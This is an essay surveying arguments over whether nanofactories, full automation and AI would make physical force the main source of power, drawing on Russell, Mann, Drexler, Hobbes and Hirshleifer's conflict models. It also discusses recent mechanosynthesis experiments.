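# Does advanced technology concentrate or spread coercive power?

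## Coercive power and how it differs from other power

Coercive power is the ability to make people act by using or threatening physical force. A soldier at a checkpoint has it, and so does a robber with a knife. In most societies a few people command far more force than everyone else, but rulers have seldom been able to rule by force alone. They have also needed taxes, workers to generate them, soldiers who would obey, and a population that mostly complied. A check on coercion is anything that stops those who command force from ruling by force alone. Arguments about technology and power are largely about whether new machines would remove such checks.

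Molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing, is one subject of these arguments. It is a proposed way to build products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Its proponents expect it to lead to the nanofactory, a machine that would make most goods, including copies of itself, from simple feedstock. Nobody has built one. Some writers think that nanofactories, or any machines that replaced human labour generally, would make force the main source of power over people. Others think that trade, rivalry and institutions would prevent this.

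### Force among the other kinds of power

In *Power*, the philosopher Russell (1938) distinguished three ways of influencing a person: acting directly on the body, by imprisoning or killing; offering rewards and punishments, as an employer does by giving or withholding a job; and shaping opinion, through propaganda in the widest sense. He used a pig hoisted aboard a ship by a rope round its middle to illustrate military and police power, and a donkey following a carrot to illustrate propaganda, since the donkey has been persuaded that walking is in its interest. These categories overlap, as Russell admitted, because every organisation uses some of each. Economic power, the ability to make people act by giving or withholding goods, work or money, is roughly what he meant by rewards and punishments.

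In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Mann (1986) identifies four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. *Sources of power*, a set of University of Sussex teaching notes on the model, traces ideological power to people's need for shared meaning, economic power to their need for subsistence, military power to the need for organised defence, and political power to the usefulness of regulating many matters from one centre. Most social theorists have not treated military power as a separate source. Schroeder, in the *Introduction* to a volume of essays on the model, calls Mann's decision to do so the model's most distinctive feature and also a contentious one.

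Mann first defined military power as physical force organised as "concentrated coercion", but he withdrew the phrase in a 2012 preface because coercion need not involve military power. A boss can coerce a worker by threatening dismissal, and a bishop can coerce a priest into silence. Mann replaced the phrase with "concentrated lethal violence", which covers gangs and paramilitaries as well as armies. Coercive power is somewhat wider than that, since it includes the policeman's baton and the locked cell, which are physical but not usually deadly.

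Critics have objected to Mann's distinction between military and political power. The historian Perry Anderson argued that a state has no special power of its own, only a mixture of force and belief. Mann replies that one could say the same of landlords, and that a state, once it exists, shapes life inside its borders in ways that force and belief don't explain. Critics also object that force lies behind every law. Mann answers that most states seldom resort to lethal military force. Police begin with riot tactics that injure but rarely kill, then come shows of force, and only then, if at all, does the army shoot to kill. He concedes that some regimes, including the Nazi and Stalinist ones, skipped the earlier steps. He also points to the many armed forces that never belonged to a state, from feudal levies to the private army of the British East India Company, and says that state armies have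 only rarely defeated guerrillas since the Second World War. Malaya and Sri Lanka are exceptions. The distinction is useful in a debate about technology because a government's tax office and its artillery regiments may gain or lose from quite different inventions.

Russell called power "naked" when it rests on neither tradition nor assent and wins only submission, through fear. Nakedness is a matter of degree, and it depends on who is subject to the power. A democratic government's power is naked towards a convinced anarchist but not towards the opposition parties, and a persecuting church's power is naked towards heretics but not towards its own sinners. Russell thought naked power was very important in history, more so than many historians of his day would admit. But he also thought that military power in most cases depends on something else, such as wealth, technical knowledge or fanaticism.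 If he was right, a change in how people acquire wealth or technical knowledge can change who commands force.

### A tax demand, a blockade and a sacking

In *The Technological Construction of Social Power* (2007), the philosopher Brey defines coercion as getting someone to do something by threatening them with a deprivation, which can range from death to lost opportunities. That definition is reasonable, but it covers both the gunman and the stingy employer. A more useful test for this report is what the power-holder would do to someone who refused.

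A tax demand is political power with coercive power in reserve. Most people who pay never meet a policeman over it, but physical force ultimately backs the demand, and anyone who keeps refusing can expect a fine, then bailiffs, then perhaps a cell. Russell agreed that the law's ultimate power is the coercive power of the state, but he thought it much more important that the law is almost powerless without public sentiment behind it. His examples were American Prohibition and Ireland in the 1880s, where most of the population sympathised with the "moonlighters", night raiders who defied the law. With a tax, coercion matters less for someone who thinks it fair, and would probably pay anyway, than for a determined refuser, who pays because of the bailiffs.

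A blockade is harder to classify because it works through hunger. Brey imagines a supermarket owner who wants a customer from the far side of town. The owner could buy the rival shop and close it, steal the customer's car, or block the road. Brey counts all three as force because people must eat and each move leaves only one place to get food. But they differ under the test of refusal. Buying out the rival is economic power, however ruthless. The roadblock is coercive power, even though hunger is what makes the customer give in, because it only works if someone is ready to stop a driver who tries to get past. Likewise, a government that declines to sell its own grain uses economic power, while one that sends warships to turn back other people's grain uses coercive power.

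Brey points out that if three people offer the same wage for mowing a lawn, none of them has power over the mower, whereas a sole employer has a great deal. Losing the only job in the district may be as frightening as a beating, but the employer's power is still economic, because an employer who meets a refusal only stops paying. Force is involved indirectly, since property law and the police who enforce it keep the sacked worker from farming the employer's idle field or taking goods from the warehouse. Wealth therefore depends on someone's force, and a lender is in a weak position when the debtor controls that force. Spanish kings borrowed at least four million ducats from the Fugger family of bankers and never repaid them.

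### Three questions that people run together

The question "Will technology make force more important?" can be about at least three things. The first is the weight of coercion, meaning how much of the power in a society rests on force rather than on wealth, belief or office. The second is the distribution of coercion, meaning how many people or groups hold the means of force, and how equally. The third is whether those who hold force use it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

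The weight of coercion in a society, meaning how much force decides, is separate from its distribution, meaning how evenly people hold it. In a valley of armed households with no court that can enforce a verdict, a family's claim to its pasture depends largely on how many cousins will turn out with guns. Coercion weighs heavily in this feud society, yet hardly anybody has more force than his neighbour. China after 1911 fell between the valley and a dictatorship. Reformers decreed a parliamentary constitution, but the public was apathetic, and by Russell's account the country soon lay under the naked power of warring military governors. Force decided nearly everything, but no one had a monopoly of it.

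Coercive power can be distributed very unequally without being used. In a well-armed democracy, the government owns tanks and aircraft while citizens own rifles at most. Yet the government does not use those weapons against its citizens, and an election can remove the people who command them. Such a government can still be strong. Schroeder describes the four-source model's distinction between despotic power, which is power over society, and infrastructural power, which is power exercised through society by means such as administration and taxation. Feudal states had little of either, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had both, and today's democracies have little despotic power but a great deal of infrastructural power.

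The weight of coercion, meaning how much of a government's power rests on force, can differ from how much force the government uses. A bankrupt dictatorship whose slogans nobody believes any more rests almost entirely on force, but its streets may stay quiet for years because everyone expects the guards to shoot. Judged only by the number of people killed, it could look gentle. A government that relies less on force can also use a lot of it. Russell observed that old governments which feel secure tend not to hunt for traitors, while a revolutionary government, which needs much more active popular support, may still produce something like the French Terror.

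In a 1984 essay on the autonomy of the state, Mann recalled a group of mainly German-speaking writers from around 1900, including Ludwig Gumplowicz, who saw the state as physical force and physical force as the prime mover of society. Their theory fell out of favour because it became entangled with Social Darwinism, racism and then Fascism, although nobody had shown it to be false everywhere. The importance of coercion relative to other kinds of power seems to vary with the period. According to Schroeder, military and economic power were the main causes of social change in modern Europe until the end of the Napoleonic Wars, when the resources that Western societies spent on war peaked, and political power mattered more afterwards.

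### What it means for a technology to favour an outcome

A technology "tends" to concentrate or spread force if its arrival makes that outcome more likely, or easier to bring about, when other things stay the same. Other things often change, so a single counterexample does not refute a claimed tendency. Heavy rain tends to flood a valley, even if a good dyke sometimes keeps the valley dry. But anyone who claims a tendency should explain how it works and what might offset it.

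Such claims vary in strength. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, separated technologies that require a particular political arrangement from those that are only strongly compatible with one. His clearest case of a requirement is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that it needs a rigid, centralised chain of command under any government. Solar power was the usual example of compatibility. Its advocates in the 1970s said that small, scattered panels suited local self-government, but not that the panels required it. "Require" here means practical necessity, as a car requires wheels, and people can be wrong about what is necessary. Winner left open whether railways and refineries need a managerial hierarchy or have merely always had one.

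Winner also asks whether the arrangement has to hold inside the technical system or in the society around it. A ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew, but that doesn't mean the port must be governed the same way. Democracies own nuclear bombs even though the bomb's chain of command is authoritarian, but Winner warns that they must work to keep the habits of that command from spreading into their politics. He had a similar worry about plutonium fuel. If reactors ran on a material that terrorists could steal, the pressure for background checks, wiretaps and informers would reach well beyond the industry. "Nanotechnology tends towards tyranny" might therefore mean that nobody could operate a nanofactory safely without a tight hierarchy around it, that the whole society would need policing, or just that tyrants would find nanofactories useful. Evidence against one of these readings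 may not apply to the others.

Brey identifies five ways in which artefacts shift power between people. The most obvious is unequal access: when Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, people without cars had a much harder time getting out. A second is the direct use of a device to control others, as with a weapon or a surveillance camera. Brey distinguishes control devices that need willing people behind them from those that do not, which matters for coercion. A speed bump slows drivers by itself, while a speed camera slows them only because officials will penalise the drivers it photographs.

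The third way is fit, since a device may suit some users better than others. Brey and Winner both use the example of the mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California. It cost more than 50,000 dollars and made sense only on big farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had removed an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who had argued that the harvester was part of a plot. So a technology can concentrate economic power without anyone intending it, and there is no obvious reason why the same could not happen with coercive power.

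A machine can also change the value of what people have to offer. A craftsman has less to bargain with, for example, when a machine can do his job. Brey's last mechanism is one-sided dependence. A village that replaces its well with piped water gains convenience but comes to depend on the water company. Brey says this gives the company power only if it also has the will and the means to exploit its position. People subject to a technology can sometimes modify it, evade it or change the rules around it, as drivers did when they bought radar detectors.

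## The argument that nanotechnology would put force first

The engineer K. Eric Drexler brought molecular nanotechnology to a wide public in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, which he reissued in 2006 as *Engines of Creation 2.0*. He imagined assemblers, programmable molecular devices that would put atoms together and could build copies of themselves. Most of the book is hopeful, but chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", deals with what governments might do with these machines. Drexler wrote that a state could use assemblers to fill people's surroundings with tiny surveillance devices, and could use AI that understood speech to listen to everyone without hiring an army of eavesdroppers.

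He then suggested that such a state might not bother to control people, because it could "discard" them. Most people are useful to a state as workers, as children who will become workers, or as parents raising those children, and most workers make, move or grow things. Assemblers would do that work, and AI could replace engineers, administrators and even leaders. The state could then prosper without any particular citizen, or in principle without any citizens.

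Drexler thought the consequences of a state no longer needing people would depend on whether it served them or exploited them. A democratic government would no longer need people as taxpayers and bureaucrats, which might not be bad. A state that had grown up exploiting people would lose its reason to keep them alive. Totalitarian governments had killed millions of their own subjects even when their power depended on labour and mass killing was expensive to organise. Drexler predicted that tyrants would lose one restraint, their need for people, but not that tyranny would arise everywhere. He concluded that an oppressive state must not be the first to get the technology.

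### Respect for people whose work nobody needs

Chris Phoenix, co-founder of a think tank called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, was more pessimistic. In *The Need For Limits* (2006), he argued that respect for individuals had rested on the value of their work. If so, democracies are in danger too, because their good behaviour depended on needing people's work, and machines would remove that need. Phoenix did not expect good character to protect people instead, since the occasional saint could not stop the decline he foresaw.

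Phoenix also considered whether abundance would make people less inclined to fight. Copying a file can do far more good than the tiny amount it costs, so the old rules of scarcity may no longer hold. He answered that digital information exists alongside the older systems without replacing them, and that spam, phishing and viruses show how badly people behave even where there is plenty. He also did not think that power struggles between leaders would provide the missing limits in an age of molecular manufacturing.

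The history of slavery casts doubt on Phoenix's claim about respect. Slaves did valuable work, but their owners did not respect them for it. A ruler may have reason to keep people alive and fed because their work is valuable, but they get a say only if they can withhold that work.

A more notorious version of the argument came from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, quoted it at length in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 and admitted he saw some merit in it. Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people and that a tiny elite kept control of the large systems. The masses would then be "superfluous, a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might exterminate them, and a humane one might use propaganda or other techniques to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted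 liberals" might look after everyone, as people look after domestic animals.

The engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel answered Joy the following month in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000). He doubted that machines could do "all things" when nobody can define precisely what people do. He also thought that anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it could use that knowledge to improve human minds, and that people could choose not to depend on machines, as the Amish do. His main objection was moral. He argued that human beings have worth because they exist, and that measuring them by their output repeats the reasoning behind the Nazi phrase "useless mouths".

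That is a good reason to condemn the elite in Kaczynski's story, but it gives them no reason to behave differently unless they already agree. Toth-Fejel himself did not rely on goodwill. He had written a position paper, "The Abuse of Power on the Eve of the Nanotechnology Revolution". The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, quotes the paper's position statement in its notice *Tihamer Toth-Fejel on Abuse of Power*. The statement cites Lord Acton's warning that power tends to corrupt and calls for precautions so that humanity survives.

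### Countries that no longer need each other

Other writers started with relations between countries. Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology with Phoenix, thought that trade and the threat of mutual nuclear destruction had prevented a third world war. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) argued that molecular manufacturing would weaken both. He imagined portable machines that made their own weight in products every day from local materials. Countries that could supply themselves would have less reason to stay on good terms, and their remaining security worries would be military.

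Deterrence would weaken because governments could not count each other's weapons. A nuclear programme needs large factories and laboratories, which other countries can track. With molecular manufacturing, engineers could test designs quickly and produce vast numbers of weapons overnight, so a government could not tell how strong its neighbour would be next month. Treder accepted that this uncertainty might make governments cautious, but he thought it might also tempt them to strike first. He also expected repeated coups, civil wars, and the breakup of nations into hostile and very powerful "tribes".

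In an earlier scenario, from the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* (a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*), Japan leads, Europe is second and the United States is behind. The leading country in it no longer depends on foreign trade and can safely make pre-emptive moves.

Tom McCarthy's essay "Molecular Nanotechnology and the World System", which was online by 1999, also dealt with the international order. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then wanted to build a superhuman AI and later became known for warning about one, called it one of the "best reasoned, most inexorable, and bloody depressing things" he had ever read. If events went as McCarthy described, Yudkowsky could hope only that a few people would get off the planet in time. Geoff Holland, writing for the Institute for Global Futures Research in 2000, reported that McCarthy expected technology to become the defining resource of the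 twenty-first century.

Holland complained that McCarthy kept writing about what nanotechnology *will* do, and that much of the reasoning assumed abundant new wealth. He wanted definitions, examples and a timetable, and recalled that people in 1950 had expected household robots by 1970. He also thought the result would depend on how far anyone could monopolise the technology and whether public institutions developed and shared it.

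In the mailing-list post that praised McCarthy, *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that a world where everyone can use violence is stable because people can gang up on anyone who starts it. With nanotechnology, the first person to use force might wipe out everyone else, leaving nobody to retaliate. He concluded that whoever got the technology first had a duty to keep it from everyone else "by any means necessary". His correspondent found this conclusion more frightening than the machines, and thought that software would hold the hardware back for a long time.

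Phoenix (2003) described a similar pair of outcomes in *Molecular Manufacturing*. He expected an arms race to create many temptations to strike first, then lead either to global domination, with harsh measures to deny others the technology, or to a series of ever more destructive wars. Once weapons had spread, he wrote, preventing guerrillas from using them would require inspecting "literally every cubic millimeter" or keeping whole populations under constant surveillance. Winner had the same kind of worry about plutonium. Treder and Phoenix therefore listed both an arms race and oppressive world government among the dangers in *Small Machines, Big Choices*.

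### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the whole case in order. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. The ruled can strike back. A ruler who goes too far risks assassination, riot or rebellion.
2. Force needs willing enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police, guards and officials who carry out a ruler's threats. Enforcers can refuse.
3. Nobody can watch everybody, so opponents can organise in secret.
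4. Rulers need the work of the ruled, who can withhold it.
5. Rulers need trade with outsiders, and they face rivals who would profit from their weakness.
6. Nanofactories, with AI to run them, would remove all five of these checks.
7. Laws, elections and customs cannot restrain rulers for long without the checks.
8. Force would therefore become the main source of power.

Yudkowsky made the point about striking back, Drexler the points about surveillance and work, and Treder the one about trade. Drexler also remarked that states have always had to use people as police and soldiers. Surprisingly, neither he nor the others said much about what happens when those people refuse, even though a ruler can't coerce anyone without them.

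Some of these steps concern the weight of coercion. Miners and farmers have some economic power over a government that needs them. If machines replace them, force counts for more, even if nobody has gained any weapons. (Friedrich Engels argued in the 1870s that force itself depends on economic production.) Similarly, countries that need each other's goods have some economic power over each other, and force counts for more between them if that need ends. The step about laws and elections also concerns weight, because office and belief count against force through them.

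The ability to strike back, the need for enforcers and the presence of rivals all affect the distribution of coercion. An army of a hundred thousand soldiers spreads force among a hundred thousand people, each of whom might refuse an order. Replacing them with machines leaves that force with whoever gives the commands. A government with rivals is not the only one with an army. Surveillance lets people who already have superior force use it earlier and on the right person. This makes an unequal distribution more dangerous and adds to the weight of coercion, without changing anyone's stock of weapons.

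The most troublesome of the writers' unstated assumptions is that all five checks would disappear together, for the same ruler. If one government had the only nanofactories, its subjects couldn't strike back and it would have no serious rivals, which is the situation Drexler feared. If everyone had one, trade would shrink, but the ability to strike back would grow enormously and there would be rivals everywhere, which is closer to Treder's world of tribes. The same spread of machines can't produce both outcomes. In both cases force would outweigh wealth and law, so the case that coercion would matter more is stronger than the case for any particular distribution of it. A dispersed world might later become a concentrated one if Yudkowsky was right about the first user of force, but that further claim needs its own evidence.

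The argument also assumes that its list of checks is complete, but the list omits public sentiment, on which Russell thought the law depended. The seventh step, that institutions can't survive alone, deals with this. Phoenix's claim about respect gives that step some support, but Drexler would have rejected the step, since he expected a democratic state to stay more or less democratic after it stopped needing anyone's labour. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid raised a related objection to Joy, that social institutions would change along with the technology.

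Finally, a ruler who can discard people still needs a motive to do it. If he needs nothing from them, he may ignore them unless they occupy land he wants or frighten him. Kaczynski's own passage includes an elite that feeds and houses everybody. So force could become the main source of power even if rulers seldom used it.

### Whether anyone could build a nanofactory

An obvious objection is that the machine may be impossible. Drexler changed his own design after 1986. In the letter that opens the 2006 edition, he called tiny self-replicating assemblers needlessly complex and inefficient, and proposed nanofactories of desktop size or larger instead. He wrote that technical studies indicated a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products in hours or less, with raw materials as the main cost. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group working towards such a machine, says the machine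 would need a simple hydrocarbon such as propane or natural gas, small amounts of a few other substances, electricity, and cooling.

Those needs would make a desktop nanofactory much easier to control than free-roaming replicators. Police could find and seize it, and a government may be able to cut off its gas and electricity. A nanofactory could presumably make its own solar panels, which would make cutting off the electricity less effective, but it would still be a piece of property in a particular place.

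Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that molecular manufacturing was impossible. After their published exchange in 2003, Drexler, who was not a neutral judge, concluded that Smalley had refuted only the popular fantasies about "nanobots". A committee of the US National Research Council examined the technical case in 2006. It wrote that error rates, speeds and efficiencies "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and asked for experiments. Drexler welcomed the report as a milestone, but it left the question open. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, also found no consensus on feasibility in 2015, and little explicit academic attention to the subject. Umbrello and Baum (2018) likewise wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that atomically precise manufacturing did not exist and might not be feasible.

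Experiments have since begun to appear, mostly from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. The company's researchers reverse this arrangement, using the method that Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) presented in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. They move a broad, flat silicon chip above tall molecules that stand on a surface. Each molecule is both the probe that images the chip and the tool that changes it.

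In May 2026 the group reported using these tools to place carbon, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). They worked in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero, using molecules that each carried a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. They removed the iodine with a voltage, switched the voltage off, and brought chip and molecule together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair, taking an image after each step. Eventually the pair bonded to a spot on the chip that they had stripped of hydrogen, and it stayed there when they pulled the molecule away. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and in other runs added a second pair to the first to make a four-carbon chain. A single pair went where they wanted it in 184 of 197 attempts,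 or 93 per cent. The last step of a more complicated eight-atom pattern worked in 27 of 32 attempts.

A month later the same laboratory reported removing atoms too. On bare silicon, the tool designed to deposit carbon did so in 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, swapped the tool's germanium atom for carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 degrees above absolute zero. They used it to make structures by removing about ten atoms one after another.

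These results are good evidence that people can build by mechanically pushing chosen atoms into chosen places, which the whole programme had assumed. They are still a very long way from a nanofactory, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the work, states that the experiments do not amount to a molecular assembler. Ten kilograms of carbon contain about 5 × 10²⁶ atoms, and the X contained eighteen. Errors also accumulate: if each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of getting a hundred steps right is less than one in a thousand. Blue and colleagues could remove some stray silicon atoms, which they describe as a preliminary form of error correction. A nanofactory would also need moving parts, vast numbers of tools working in parallel, and a machine that makes more of its own tools, none of which the two experiments tested.

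Even a working nanofactory need not favour rulers in every respect. Umbrello and Baum expected atomically precise manufacturing to increase material wealth and worsen violence by rogue actors, but judged its net effect on surveillance ambiguous. Sparrow (2009), in *The social impacts of nanotechnology*, expected nanotechnology to significantly affect the balance of power between citizens and governments.

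### Whether full automation would be enough

Much of the argument would hold even if nanofactories turned out to be impossible, because a large part of it already depended on AI. Drexler's assemblers replace the people who make things, but his AI systems listen to conversations and replace the administrators. In a paper in the Foresight Institute's archives, the physicist Mark Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable, and that "any military production system fully automated by advanced artificial intelligence" would do the same. Each side would feel pressure to start a full-scale build-up before the other did. Once their forces were in close contact at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have an advantage.

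General-purpose robots made in ordinary factories could thus remove a ruler's need for workers. If they could also guard, patrol and fight, they would remove the need for willing enforcers, and software could watch the population through ordinary cameras and phones. None of this requires nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would make weapons and sensors smaller, cheaper and more numerous, which would affect how easily the population could fight back, but a large enough army of conventional robots might defeat a population armed with rifles.

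A fully automated country without nanofactories would still depend on trade, because few countries have all the ore, fuel, chemical plants and chip factories it would need. A machine that makes nearly everything from propane would remove most of that dependence, and could do so even for a group much smaller than a country. Treder's self-sufficient tribes therefore depend on something like a nanofactory, while Drexler's state that discards its workers needs only machines that can do their jobs. The economist Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, doubted that people would give up the worldwide division of labour even if they had nanofactories.

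## Hobbes: what follows when anyone can kill anyone

The idea that the ruled can always strike back is much older than the nanotechnology debate. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made it the starting point of his case for absolute government. Most of the reasoning is in chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*.

### The argument of chapter 13

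Hobbes begins by arguing that people are equal in their vulnerability to one another. He grants that some are plainly stronger than others, but says the weakest "has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Even a strong man has to sleep, eats food others have cooked, and can't fight five attackers at once. Hobbes thought minds were even more equal than bodies, because prudence comes from experience and everyone gets experience at the same rate. As evidence, he joked that almost everybody is satisfied with his own share of wisdom, which is usually a sign that the shares are equal.

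People with equal abilities have equal hopes of getting what they want. If two of them want the same thing and can't both have it, they become enemies. Someone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to band together and take it, perhaps along with his liberty or his life. The new owners then face the same danger from others.

Fear makes this worse. A person who expects an attack does best to strike first, and to keep mastering others until nobody left can hurt him. A few people also enjoy conquest and pursue it beyond what their safety requires. Everyone else would be content with modest holdings but has to expand too, because people who only defend themselves will not last. Hobbes lists glory as a third cause of quarrels, after gain and fear, since men will fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

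Hobbes argues that people who live without a common power to frighten them all are at war, every man against every man. They need not be fighting all the time. He compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain for days rather than a shower or two. Nobody can count on keeping what he makes, so there is no farming, shipping, building or learning, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". There is no property or injustice either, because nobody has made any law.

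People in this condition fear death and want comfort, so they have good reason to agree on terms of peace. But whoever keeps the agreement first is in danger if nobody can make the others keep it. Hobbes concluded that they must all hand their strength to one man or one assembly, the sovereign, who can punish anyone who breaks the peace.

Hobbes expected readers to doubt this picture of human nature, and asked them to look at their own habits. They carry weapons on journeys, lock their doors at night and lock their chests even from their servants, all in a country with laws and armed officers. He admitted that the war of all against all had never existed over the whole world. As examples of it, he gave the peoples of America, whom he knew only by report, and civil war, which England had just been through.

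Some societies without a sovereign have done much better than Hobbes would predict. Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, a survey friendly to stateless order, describe medieval Iceland, where chieftains held courts but no public body enforced their judgments. A victim who won a case could collect the compensation himself or sell the claim to someone better able to collect it. The system lasted more than 300 years. The economist David Friedman, working from the sagas, calculated that killings in its most violent years were about as common as in the modern United States. Sagas are weak evidence for crime rates, and Iceland was small and unusual, but a war of all against all should have killed far more people.

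Hobbes's treatment of motives may be a weak point. Peter Vanderschraaf, in *War or peace?* (2006), criticises earlier analyses of anarchy for giving everyone the same preferences. He reads Hobbes as describing a mix of moderates, who most want mutual cooperation, and dominators, who would rather exploit others. Whether peace survives then depends on how many dominators there are and how quickly the moderates learn to distrust strangers, which nobody can work out by reasoning alone.

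### A limit on masters, and a reason for having one

Equal vulnerability limits private domination. A man who enslaves his neighbours has to live among people who can kill him, and any gang can meet a bigger one. But equal vulnerability is also Hobbes's reason for concentrating force, since people who can all kill each other will want somebody to stop them. In his natural condition, people face an enormous amount of coercion, and the power to coerce is spread almost equally among them. The sovereign holds far more of that power than anyone else so that, on most days, people can farm and trade without thinking about force.

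The sovereign is no harder to kill than anyone else, but he has the advantage that other people, including his enforcers, obey him. Hobbes therefore concentrates command of force without making anyone invulnerable. If everyone deserted the sovereign, he would have no one to protect him while he slept.

A generation later, John Locke objected in his *Second Treatise of Government* that it is much worse to be exposed to one man who commands a hundred thousand than to a hundred thousand separate men. Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton, two modern philosophers who started from Hobbes's premises, also settled on limited government rather than his absolute ruler. As Powell and Stringham report, Kavka held that a state is better than anarchy only if it doesn't threaten people's security more than the alternatives would. Hampton thought that cooperation was in everyone's long-term interest but that a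 few short-sighted people would drive the rest to strike first.

Advanced technology could upset Hobbes's first premise in two opposite ways. First, it could make one person or group almost impossible to kill, for example with machine guards that need no sleep and never change sides. The others would then have no threat to bargain with, and the strong party would not need their consent. Hobbes wrote in chapter 31 of *Leviathan* that any man with irresistible power could have ruled everyone by that power alone, with no covenant, though he thought only God had such power.

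Alternatively, technology could make everyone much better at killing. People would still be equals, but they would be far more dangerous to each other, so they would have more reason to want a sovereign. If Hobbes's reasoning is sound, force becomes concentrated in both cases, by conquest in the first and by consent in the second. But the conclusion in the second case depends on his claim that equals without a ruler can't stay at peace.

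### How much an advantage in force is worth

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when that claim is true. He defined anarchy as a situation in which people or groups can seize and hold resources, with no higher authority to set the rules. His examples include rival states, Chicago gangs under Prohibition, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. He argued that such situations can be stable rather than chaotic, with each side dividing its effort between using what it has and fighting to keep it or get more.

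Suppose that two sides put amounts of force F₁ and F₂ into a conflict. The share that goes to side 1 is

F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

where m is the decisiveness of conflict, meaning how strongly a given advantage in force turns into a larger share of what is fought over. (The result can also stand for the chance of winning the whole prize.) If side 1 has twice the force of side 2 and m is 0.5, then 2 to the power of 0.5 is about 1.41, and side 1 gets 1.41/2.41, or 59 per cent. If m is 1 it gets 2/3, or 67 per cent. If m is 3 it gets 8/9, or 89 per cent.

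| Advantage in force | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 89% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99.9% |

A side with a tenth of its enemy's force keeps about a quarter of the prize when decisiveness is low, but almost nothing when it is high.

Hirshleifer concluded that anarchy lasts only if everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive and decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns. A simplified version of his model shows why decisiveness matters. Two sides divide all their resources by the formula every year, and both sides always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting. Side 1 starts with twice as much as side 2. If m is 0.5, its advantage shrinks to 1.41 to 1 after a year and 1.19 to 1 after two, so the sides drift back towards equality. If m is 1, the advantage stays at 2 to 1. If m is 3, it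 grows to 8 to 1 after a year and 512 to 1 after two, by which point side 1 has in effect become the government.

Anarchy can break down into rule by one, or into what Hirshleifer called amorphy, in which nobody holds anything long enough to defend it. Fish in the open sea live like this, because their food moves about too much to be worth guarding.

Other economists have found anarchy more stable than he did, and Powell and Stringham summarise several of their replies. Kevin Dowd objected that people could settle disputes peacefully through customs and private judges. Grossman, Kim and Mendoza changed the model so that people fight with their own time and effort, which nobody can take from them, instead of with the resources they are fighting over. Anarchy then survived even without strongly diminishing returns to fighting. This makes sense because a loser who keeps the means of fighting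 can try again. Kjell Hausken dropped the assumption that each side acts as one person. Members of a group would rather let others in the group do the fighting, which keeps the violence down.

Two of these replies would be weaker if machines did the fighting. A robot army, unlike a person's time and effort, is a resource the winner can capture or destroy, and it has no members who hold back from fighting. Hirshleifer's more pessimistic model may therefore fit automated forces better than it fitted human ones.

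### Refuges and better weapons

The formula compares forces by their ratio, and this has some odd consequences. In an earlier paper, Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that a side which puts in nothing loses everything to an opponent who puts in the smallest amount. Two unarmed neighbours could therefore never stay unarmed, because whoever picked up a single stick would jump from half the prize to all of it. He offered an alternative in which the result depends on the difference between the forces:

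1 / (1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁)))

Here k measures how much a given difference counts. Peace and submission can both now last. In one of his examples, k is 0.04 and one side values the prize at 400, the other at 100. The first side spends about 66 on fighting. The other spends nothing and still keeps about 7 per cent of the prize, because even an unopposed victor finds it hard to locate and carry off everything.

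Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to suit an open battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons stay effective. He expected the difference formula to suit wars where there are places to hide, information is poor and the victor tires. Surveillance devices like those Drexler imagined would presumably remove the hiding places and so reduce the loser's 7 per cent.

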